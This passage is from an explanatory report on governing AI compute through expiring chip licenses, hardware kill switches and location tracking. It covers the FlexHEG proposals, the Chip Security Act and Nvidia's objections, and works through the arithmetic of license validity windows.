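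As long as the ordinary blocks still worked, the chip would stop when their shorter licenses ran out. If someone broke the signatures, the monthly blocks would matter and might let the chip run for another month.

### Prototypes and criticism

The 2025 paper describes a design, and nobody has reported manufacturing a chip with these blocks. Work has continued since. James Petrie's page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building off-switches for AI chips among his current projects. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called "Security Block Architecture".

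The closest thing to a published prototype is a Princeton student thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote and tested circuit descriptions of a kill switch for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at two billion cycles a second. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

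This is good evidence that a chip can check an authenticated command with little overhead, but weaker evidence for Petrie's blocks, because the thesis uses a stored secret key and a replay counter, and Petrie's main design uses neither. Forzani's switch also acts only when it receives a signal, so a chip that never receives one keeps running.

Ma and Forzani object to shutting down whole chips because this also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. The second objection applies more to the issuer and its signing key than to thousands of separate blocks. They would instead slow a chip by restricting parts of its memory system. In simulations of an A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and some combinations reduced it further. Slowing chips may be useful while people investigate a misbehaving AI system. But it seems too mild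 a penalty for an expired license, since 100,000 chips at a fifth of their speed would still do the work of 20,000.

Ansari sees the redundancy as the design's strength and the exposure of the blocks as its weakness, since they are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them. Petrie replies that modern circuits are too fine for most editing tools to resolve, and that putting the security transistors right beside the logic they control makes each cut risky. No one has tested these claims on a real chip.

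The scheme would not cover existing chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that manufacturers can't add licensing to chips already in use unless those chips have suitable firmware. Suitable firmware would not be enough for Petrie's blocks, because they have to be built into the circuit at the factory.

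## Licenses that expire on a fixed date

If every license carries an end date, the issuer knows the last day on which any licensed chip can run. That day is the latest end date the issuer has ever signed, so it needs no reports from the chips. The date stays the same whether a chip has been busy, idle, slowed down or in storage. If licenses limit the amount of use instead, the issuer can't know the last day, because the operator can spread the remaining allowance over any length of time.

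Fixed expiry dates matter most to a treaty body, whose members may fear that one of them is holding idle chips in reserve. Any licenses saved for those chips would expire on the same day as all the others.

A time limit works this way only if it names a calendar date. A license for "30 days from loading" needs only a timer, but an operator could keep it for a year before loading it. O'Gara and colleagues argue for a real-time clock, which tracks the calendar date. It would keep operators from saving up licenses and using them all at once, help the chip take licenses in the intended order, and let a license specify a time after which the chip won't activate it. Unlike a fixed end date, a last activation date still lets the chip run after that date has passed. If the last activation date is March 31 and the license lasts 30 days, a chip that loads it that day runs until April 30.

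### Operating licenses in the FlexHEG reports

Three reports from April 2025 describe time-limited licenses as part of a larger system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip and can block work that breaks a rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) outline the license in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. An authority could require a license for any use of the chip, or only for very large training runs, in which case it would license developers that pass an audit. If a developer later broke a regulation, the authority would refuse to renew its license. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions rough sketches and are not confident that every mechanism would be feasible or desirable.

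*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each license could specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. The operator would then have to install updates when renewing. With three-month licenses, an operator could put off an update for up to three months.

The design leaves open whose signature a license needs. One government's might be enough, or the chip might require signatures from a majority or all of a group. If a license needs *k* signatures from *n* governments, the chip stops only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. With five governments, all five must refuse if one signature is enough, and three must refuse if three signatures are required. If all five signatures are required, any one government can stop every chip.

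*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a design in which the chip's rules would also expire. Each firmware update would have a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and longer once the firmware was stable, and an onboard clock would track it. New rules would need every approving government's signature, so if governments disagreed, the old rules could expire before new ones were approved, locking down everyone's chips. A government that had found a way around the mechanism on its own chips might even refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips. The paper therefore suggests requiring fewer signatures, perhaps one or a majority, to extend the existing rules.

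If one government's signature is enough for an extension, that government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three governments, any two could threaten to withhold the signatures the third needs for its chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs, so that the government can't sign conflicting extensions. They leave the details to further research.

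Such a record might also help a government prove that it has not licensed a particular chip. Petrie and colleagues want states to be able to prove this to one another, so that a state can know another's chip is off without inspecting it. The proof would be much weaker if licenses allowed a set amount of use instead of expiring on a fixed date, because the chip might still be running on an old license.

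A country that depends on licenses will also worry about losing them through sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers having some of that country's own chips approve license requests, and suggests storing spare chips for this purpose in highly secure places.

When their licenses expire, FlexHEG chips could revert to a "baseline ruleset" instead of shutting down completely. These permanent minimum permissions might allow small clusters, or particular AI models that governments have signed as safe. This would limit the issuer's power over owners. But the issuer couldn't reliably make owners install corrections to the baseline rules, so any loophole could stay open.

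### The pause button

The "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also depends on refusing renewals. Chips would check in periodically, over a network or through people who carry the requests, and approval could be automatic in normal conditions. The issuer could refuse a chip that had moved to a prohibited country, had links to a banned organisation or had come under new export controls. To pause AI development, the issuer would stop renewing licenses for large-scale work.

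The proposal allows licenses limited by use or by time, but mostly describes a budget of operations for each chip. Expiry dates seem clearly better for a pause. If every license in the world ended on the last day of the month, refusing to renew them would start the pause everywhere on one known day.

The paper rates licensing through firmware as easy to deploy, with less than a year of research needed, but weak against tampering. Licenses that expire on a fixed date would probably take longer to introduce, because the time estimate is based on Petrie's 2024 design, which counts clock cycles and has no calendar. A firmware update can't add the battery a chip would need to keep time while the power is off, and the chip can't rely on the server's clock because the operator can set it to any date.

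### Twelve licenses handed over in advance

Suppose an issuer gives a site twelve licenses for each chip on January 1, each valid for a different calendar month. If the issuer decides on March 31 that the chips should stop, it can't take back the licenses for April to December, because the site already holds them and can ignore any message canceling them. The issuer can only refuse to sign licenses for the following year, so the chips can run until December 31.

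If the twelve licenses counted use instead, with each allowing a month of work at full speed, the issuer couldn't take those back either. But the chips could do different amounts of work after March 31:

| Chip | With dated licenses | With use-based licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Busy since January 1 | Nine months of work, ending by December 31 | Nine months of work, ending on December 31 at full speed or later at a lower speed |
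| Idle until March 31 | Nine months of work, ending by December 31 | Twelve months of work, ending the following March 31 at the earliest |
| In storage until the following January | None | Twelve months of work, at any time |

With fixed expiry dates, the idle chip loses the three months it had saved, and the stored chip loses everything it had saved. The busy chip doesn't stop any sooner.

If monthly licenses had only end dates, the operator could load December's license in January and run on it all year. Start dates prevent that, but a site that holds all twelve licenses can still run all year, as it could with a single annual license. Dividing the year into months therefore helps only if the issuer, or someone it trusts, holds back the later licenses. If the issuer handed over three at a time, as the previous three ran out, it would never have to wait more than three months for the site's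 licenses to expire.

The certainty of a fixed date has drawbacks for honest owners. If a chip spends March in repair, its owner loses a month of licensed use. If new licenses arrive late, every chip on the site stops at once, while chips on use-based licenses may run out at different times. The issuer can reduce this risk by delivering each license a few days early, but it might then have to wait up to that many days longer for a halt.

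### A clock that keeps running in the warehouse

A chip must have the correct date when it first starts up in a customer's data center, which may be months after it leaves the factory. Its clock must keep running through shipping, storage and every power cut. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne already want a battery to keep the enclosure's tamper sensors working without outside power, and the same battery could run the clock. They list a reliable real-time clock among the guarantee processor's requirements, but would also accept a cycle counter for enforcing licenses, despite the risk of stockpiling.

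An operator could stop the clock by removing an exposed battery, but nobody can replace a sealed one without opening the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a larger battery outside the enclosure, which staff could replace, and a smaller one inside. If the outer battery stayed disconnected for longer than a replacement should take, the inner one would trigger a protective response. Capacitors could trigger the same response if the inner battery ran down unexpectedly fast.

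Some small devices that often lose power keep time without a battery by measuring how far a capacitor has discharged. If the voltage falls from *V*<sub>0</sub> to *V*, the elapsed time is *RC* ln(*V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*), where *C* is the capacitance and *R* is the resistance through which the capacitor discharges. According to *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (2026), timing longer outages takes a larger capacitor and more energy, and the capacitor wears out. As its capacitance falls, it discharges faster and the clock overestimates how long the power was off. After a 10% loss, the clock would measure 30 days in storage as about 33. Licenses would then expire early, which is safe for the issuer but unfair to the owner. A capacitor might keep time during a battery change, but it is poorly suited to timing months of storage.

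For monthly licenses, the clock doesn't have to be very accurate, since an error of a few minutes hardly matters, but it has to keep running and the owner must not be able to adjust it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up, with its rate constantly corrected for temperature and pressure. If the sensor readings were abnormal, the chip could delete its private keys.

### When a chip has lost the time

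Some batteries will fail, and a chip will then start up without knowing the date. Assuming one would be a serious mistake. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) describes this fault in devices that check digital permissions. Some had no clock battery, and after a complete loss of power their clocks occasionally returned to a factory date, which could make an expired permission look valid. The developers fixed this by having each device save the time whenever it reached the server. If the clock showed a time earlier than the saved one at the next startup, the device had to get the time from the network.

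This check catches a clock that jumps backward, but it can miss one that stops. Suppose an AI chip last saved the time at the end of June 10 and then had no power until September 1. The chip detects the fault if its clock restarts at January 1. But if the clock resumes from June 10, the check passes, and the June license works for 20 days in September. The chip therefore has to record that its clock lost power, whatever date the clock shows.

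When a chip detects that it has lost the time, the safest response is to halt. It can then generate a nonce and request a signed message from the issuer containing that nonce and the current date. Until staff fix the battery, the chip has to repeat this request after every power cut, much as it would under Petrie's 2025 design.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest studying a harsher response, in which a complete loss of power triggers the same measures as tampering. That would discourage attackers from draining the battery, but if those measures included deleting keys, it could ruin a shipment that had spent too long in storage. A short grace allowance would be easier on owners. However, an operator could disconnect the battery to get the allowance, and do so again each time it ran out, unless the chip kept a lasting record of the allowances it had granted.

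### Combining a date, a use limit and a sequence number

One license can combine an expiration with a limit on use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a firmware license that names the chip, allows a fixed number of operations or amount of clock time, and includes an expiration. A regulator or the other party to an agreement would sign the license, which could be delivered on a physical drive. In *Resourced Authority*, a device also halts when its license expires or runs out. Ansari takes from RAND the idea that the H100's existing counters could track use if engineers added logic to enforce the license's maximum.

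A March license might carry serial number 43, a window from March 1 to March 31, and an allowance of 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. After accepting the license, the chip runs until it uses up the cycles or the month ends. A chip that runs continuously from March 1 at two billion cycles a second stops on March 18. A lightly used chip stops at the end of March 31 and can't carry its remaining cycles into April.

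With all three limits in place, an operator who defeats one of them still faces the others:

| What the operator defeats | What the operator gains | What still limits the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Use of licenses outside their months | Each license works only once, so total work can't exceed the allowances already delivered |
| The usage meter | Full-speed work for the whole month | The end date |
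| The record of used serial numbers | Repeated use of one license within its month | The end date |

If an operator defeats the clock, the scheme still counts use, which is a useful limit. But the combination gives operators a new reason to run the clock fast, because that would unlock later months' allowances early. It also does not protect against a firmware flaw that lets an operator skip all three checks.

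Fixed expiry dates also make it safer for the issuer to send more spare licenses for restarts, because spares for March stop working on April 1.

If a license had both an expiry date and a use limit, honest owners would have more ways to lose service, since a used-up allowance, a late renewal or a flat battery could each stop a chip. An issuer that mainly wants chips to stop on a known date could set the use limit high enough that it rarely affects honest owners, and keep it as a backstop in case someone defeats the clock. But a chip that has lost the time should not keep running on its remaining use allowance, because an operator could then turn a dated license into a use-based one by cutting the wire to the clock's battery.

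## The case for tracking chips instead of letting them expire

Some critics of expiring licenses think a chip should never shut itself down. They would have chips report their location, or have inspectors visit them, and let people decide what to do when something looks wrong. US policy is moving toward this approach, although parts of the chip industry oppose mandatory tracking too.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

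The best-known statement against chips that can be disabled is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes it to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. He calls a built-in way to disable chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argues that it is a vulnerability no matter who is meant to use it.

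Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read users' encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Reber calls kill switches single points of failure and compares one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He does not object to monitoring software that customers choose and control.

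Much of this criticism applies poorly to expiring licenses. Reber objects to switches that work remotely, without the owner's knowledge or consent. A license scheme would be public and would need no "off" command, so a thief who stole the issuer's signing key couldn't switch any chips off. The objection about single points of failure is harder to answer, because every licensed chip depends on that key.

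Reber also notes that Nvidia's processors run CT scanners and air-traffic radar. Licenses would mostly cover data center chips, so a regulator could exempt the scanner itself. But a hospital's software may well run in a data center.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026. As Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports, prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version for the annual defense bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives several examples of acceptable checks on exported chips:

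- Someone audits or counts the chips at their approved site from time to time.
- A company with headquarters in the United States, or another body the government trusts, periodically confirms that it controls the chips and can account for all of them. The bill calls this an attestation, but it is a company's assurance and not a report signed by the chip.
- A trusted server sends the chip a signal, or "ping", and times the reply.

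The Commerce Department would choose among them, and could set different rules for different regions and companies.

Timing a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply comes back within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key, or a computer near the server could answer in its place.

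Location verification can tell Malaysia from mainland China but not one data center from its neighbour. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method is also cheap. An early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

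In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET describes how his team compared five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Inventory software failed on security, which is a reason to be wary of the bill's second option, since a company's assurance depends on the reliability of its inventory.

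Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, or presumably bring missing chips back.

### Whether any current bill would disable chips

The bill has moved away from disabling chips since Cotton introduced it:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
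|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion |
| What leads to a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Commerce has no instruction to require a kill switch |

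The 2025 study clause alarmed critics. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets the clause as covering slowdowns and kill switches. The June amendment drops the clause and adds that nothing in the amendment may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area).

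The amendment doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't plainly forbid Commerce from requiring one, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact. The Center for AI Safety therefore goes further than the wording when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Requiring one would take a separate decision, which would probably end up in court.

The bill now looks likely to pass as part of the defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators planned to include it and two related bills. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress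 had not released the final text.

The other two bills wouldn't disable chips either. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

The closest thing in Congress to an operating license is a plan from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act. He described it to *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, and the license would be verified before the chip could connect. If the check happens only then, it would do nothing about a chip that never connects and might let one that had already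 connected run indefinitely, whereas an expiring license covers both cases.

### Industry objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even the milder approach. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

The Center for AI Safety's rebuttal also addresses other objections from trade groups. The groups want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it. They also point out that many data centers are air-gapped, and expect foreign buyers to turn away from American chips that carry trackers. The center replies that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, that on-site audits can cover air-gapped sites, and that nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it.

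Foster's account makes "infeasible" hard to believe. He says when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account, so his memory is the only source for the quotation. But Nvidia has since announced location checks of its own.

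Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Expiring licenses don't solve this by themselves, because the issuer would have to investigate who uses the chips before renewing, just as investigators would under a tracking scheme.

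### Nvidia's own location checks

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

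That number is small compared with the scale of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia also gave no start date.

Nvidia called its fleet software "Opt-In" when it announced it in December 2025. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must now join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software is therefore no longer optional for these customers, which weakens Reber's contrast between optional software and imposed controls. The penalty for staying out seems to be commercial. Nothing in the announcement would stop a chip from working if it failed to report.

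### Depending on a foreign issuer

Reber's statement was also meant for a Chinese audience. Nvidia published it in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's complaint about the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology." Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch or backdoor.

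The suspicion alone was enough to get Nvidia summoned. With expiring licenses, buyers would know that a foreign government could let their chips lapse. That government might refuse to renew the licenses during a tariff dispute or a war, and the buying country's banks, laboratories and armed forces would have to plan for that. Some governments would probably accept slower chips to avoid the risk, and over time that would shrink the share of the world's computing power that the issuer controls.

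The Center for AI Safety, which supports tracking, argues that if the United States can verify where chips are, it can sell more of them to trusted countries instead of restricting whole regions. This is plausible when buyers only have to let their chips answer location pings. It is less persuasive for expiring licenses, because buyers also risk having their chips shut down.

Tracking doesn't remove the sovereignty objection, though. China complained about location tracking as well as remote shutdown, and a government may not want a foreign company to know where its computers are. Some license designs require signatures from several governments, which would reduce the dependence on any one of them, but a buyer outside the group would still depend on its members.

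### A missed report and a missed renewal

A tracking scheme and a license scheme can use the same message. The chip signs a reply, and a server checks the signature and how long the reply took to arrive. If no reply arrives, a tracking scheme calls for an inquiry, and the chip keeps working in the meantime. Under a license scheme, the chip stops working when its current license expires.

In the CNAS case, a smuggler's shell company moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. If the chips had been tracked, they would have stopped responding or taken too long to reply. The seller would have asked what happened, the shell company would have blamed a network fault, and an official might have found an empty room some weeks later. By then the chips would have been in use in China. The inquiry could still have exposed the reseller and made the next shipment harder. Feldgoise likewise argues that tracking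 produces leads and raises smugglers' costs, but that no enforcement system will prevent smuggling completely.

Expiration would stop those chips only if the issuer refused to renew their licenses. If the issuer asked only for device IDs by email, the shell company could keep requesting licenses and forward them to China. The issuer needs some evidence of where the chips are, and a ping or an inspection is the obvious way to get it.

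Tracking does much less harm to a careless operator than expiring licenses do. Suppose 100,000 chips check in every month and a badly configured firewall blocks one in a thousand. With tracking, the owner of those 100 chips gets a query, and the House amendment requires Commerce to allow reasonable time to verify or repair a failed check. With licenses, the 100 chips stop unless someone fixes the firewall before the licenses expire, which could delay a whole training job. But with tracking, someone has to look into all 100 cases, and a smuggler's silent chips look the same as the blocked ones.

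Tracking works better against a state that stays in the agreement and cheats in secret than against one that leaves openly. When a state leaves openly, other governments already know, so missed reports add little. The state can expel the inspectors, ignore the pings and keep every chip running while other governments argue about sanctions. If its chips need licenses, the other governments can stop signing new ones, and the chips will stop working when their current licenses expire unless the state can break the locks.

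### The reply from those who favor expiry

People who favor expiry can accept that tracking is cheaper, gentler and closer to becoming law, but they reply that it depends on investigators to follow up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Supporters of location checks answer that the checks show investigators where to look, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Better leads help, but a small staff still has to drop some cases, and the chips in those cases keep working.

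Even a successful inquiry may come too late, because a training run can finish in a few months and punishing the reseller afterward doesn't undo it. The commercial penalty of losing partner status matters only to a company that hopes to buy more chips. The Center for AI Safety offers as reassurance that a tracked chip would keep processing AI workloads "exactly as designed, even if moved to a different location," but for anyone worried about what smuggled chips will compute, this is the main defect of tracking.

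This argument seems right about determined smugglers and states that have stopped cooperating. It is weaker as a case against tracking, because the issuer needs location checks to know which renewals to refuse. Tracking and expiry could work together if renewal required a successful location check. Suppose chips checked in every week and each successful check renewed the license for 90 days. An honest owner who missed one check would have more than ten further chances to fix the problem, and investigators could start asking questions after the first missed check. A smuggler's chips would stop within 90 days of their last successful check. This arrangement would not satisfy a buyer who objects to needing any foreign signature, and 90 days is much too slow for an emergency halt.

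## How long a license should last

A 90-day license expires too slowly for an emergency halt, but a one-hour license would stop a law-abiding data center almost every time its network failed. A refusal to renew has the same effect on a chip as an outage. No new license arrives, and the chip keeps running until the old one expires. So any time the issuer allows an honest owner for repairs is also time in which a defiant owner can keep running the chips after a refusal.

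### The arithmetic of a validity window

Let *L* be the license's validity window, and suppose the operator renews after a fraction *r* of it has passed. Each renewal resets the time left to *L* instead of adding *L* to it. With a 30-day license and *r* = 1/2, the operator renews every 15 days, and the time left on the license varies between 15 and 30 days.

Three formulas follow:

- The guaranteed outage tolerance is (1 − *r*)*L*. The worst moment for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when the chip has exactly that much time left.
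- The average time to halt is (1 − *r*/2)*L*. If the issuer starts refusing at a random moment, the last renewal was on average *rL*/2 ago, and the chip runs for the rest of the window. The longest possible delay is *L*, when the refusal comes just after a renewal.
- The renewal load for *N* chips is *N*/(*rL*), because each chip renews once every *rL*.

The formulas assume that each license takes effect as soon as the issuer signs it and that the operator has no spare licenses. One stockpiled license would add another *L* to the time to halt.

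Take a cluster of 100,000 chips of the H100 class, and assume that each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they do about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. With *r* = 1/2, the results are:

| Window | Guaranteed outage tolerance | Average time to halt | Renewals per day | Average computation after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 18 hours | 200,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
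| 30 days | 15 days | 22.5 days | 6,667 | 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| 180 days | 90 days | 135 days | 1,111 | 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |

In the worst case, the time to halt and the computation are a third higher.

Even with one-day licenses, a cluster of about 200,000 chips would send only just over two renewal requests a second. If each chip had 10,000 separately licensed circuits, as in Petrie's 2025 design, the cluster would need about 23,000 signatures a second.

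### What an operator could train after a refusal

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The example cluster could do that many in 29 days. After a refused renewal, it could still do, on average, under 3% of that amount with a one-day license, 78% with a 30-day license, and nearly five times that amount with a 180-day license.

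The 30-day license looks even worse in two cases. If the refusal came just after a renewal, the cluster would have just enough time to start and finish a new run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the operator was already halfway through such a run, it would need another 14.5 days, and a 30-day license renewed halfway through each term would always have at least 15 days left when the refusal came.

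The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> is also a ceiling for those models, many of which "used considerably less", according to Anthropic as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The LessWrong user notes that the count includes training after the first, largest stage, and calls the low figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The example cluster would pass that threshold in under three days.

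The most capable models may need more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. He uses a rough guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Fable 5. That would take the example cluster 87 days, which is too long for a 30-day license but well within a 180-day one.

Nesov also guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, an issuer would have to cut a 30-day window to ten days to allow the same progress after a refusal. This is a good reason to write the window into each license, where the issuer can change it, and to use the chip's hardware only to set an upper limit.

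The number of operations matters less if the danger comes from an AI system that is already running. Using a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so the issuer would care about how many hours pass before the chips stop, and even an average of 18 hours might be too long.

### The windows that proposals name

Few proposals specify how long a license should last. O'Gara and colleagues list the amount of work each license should allow as an open research question, and say only that smaller limits mean more frequent renewals, which have benefits and drawbacks for governance. In the firmware design, Petrie wants the issuer to choose a number of licenses that eases the burden on owners but still lets the issuer halt the chips in an emergency. He adds that scarce permanent memory on existing chips may force the issuer to use longer licenses.

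In the 2025 paper, Petrie suggests licenses valid for "days" but assumes two per circuit per day when he estimates the total number. For a variant that records each license in permanent memory, the assumed rate is one a day.

A site can receive two licenses a day even if each one is valid for days. If a license lasts three days and the operator renews every 12 hours, *r* is 1/6. By the formulas, the site can always survive an outage of two and a half days, and the average time to halt is two and three-quarter days. Petrie doesn't set out this schedule, and his circuits would need a cap on their allowance for it to work.

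### Renewing early

That example shows that the easiest way to improve the tradeoff is to lower *r*. For a guaranteed outage tolerance *T*, the window has to be *T*/(1 − *r*), and the average time to halt is *T*(1 − *r*/2)/(1 − *r*). As *r* falls toward zero, the time to halt falls toward *T* but never below it. An issuer that promises every site can survive a week without contact therefore has to accept that chips will run for at least a week after it refuses to renew their license.

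An issuer can get close to that minimum by having operators renew early. The table shows three ways for the same 100,000 chips to survive a seven-day outage:

| Renew after | Window needed | Average time to halt | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the window | 70 days | 38.5 days | 1,587 |
| 50% of the window | 14 days | 10.5 days | 14,286 |
| 10% of the window | 7.8 days | 7.4 days | 128,571 |

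Moving from the first row to the second cuts the average delay by four weeks and adds about 13,000 requests a day. Moving from the second row to the third cuts the delay by only three more days and multiplies the daily requests by nine. That may still be worthwhile if renewal is automatic, but probably not if someone has to carry each license to the site.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a similar problem with workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server gives a workstation a lease on a file, say for ten seconds, and during that time it won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. A longer lease means fewer messages between the workstation and the server, but a longer wait after a crash.

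Short leases were almost as efficient as permanent ones. In a trace of real file use, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent to about a tenth of what the workstation would need if it checked with the server at every read. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

License renewals follow the same curve. Lengthening the license from one day to two cuts the example cluster's requests by 100,000 a day, while lengthening it from 30 days to 31 cuts them by about 215. Once a license lasts a few days, the issuer has little reason to lengthen it just to reduce load.

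Gray and Cheriton subtract the delivery time and an allowance for disagreement between clocks from the useful life of each lease. When they modeled a slower network, with round trips of a tenth of a second, responses were 10.1% slower with a ten-second lease than with a permanent one, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease. For chips, if a renewal takes a time *d* from request to delivery, the outage tolerance falls to (1 − *r*)*L* − *d*, so a site that depends on couriers needs a longer window than one with a network link.

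Some of Gray and Cheriton's results don't carry over to chip licenses. They treat failures as too rare to affect average performance, and a workstation whose lease expires simply requests another from the server. But a chip stops when its license expires, so rare failures cause most of the disruption. Their leases also depend on reliable clocks and on workstations that follow the protocol, and a license issuer can't assume either.

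### Web certificates and Nvidia's software licenses

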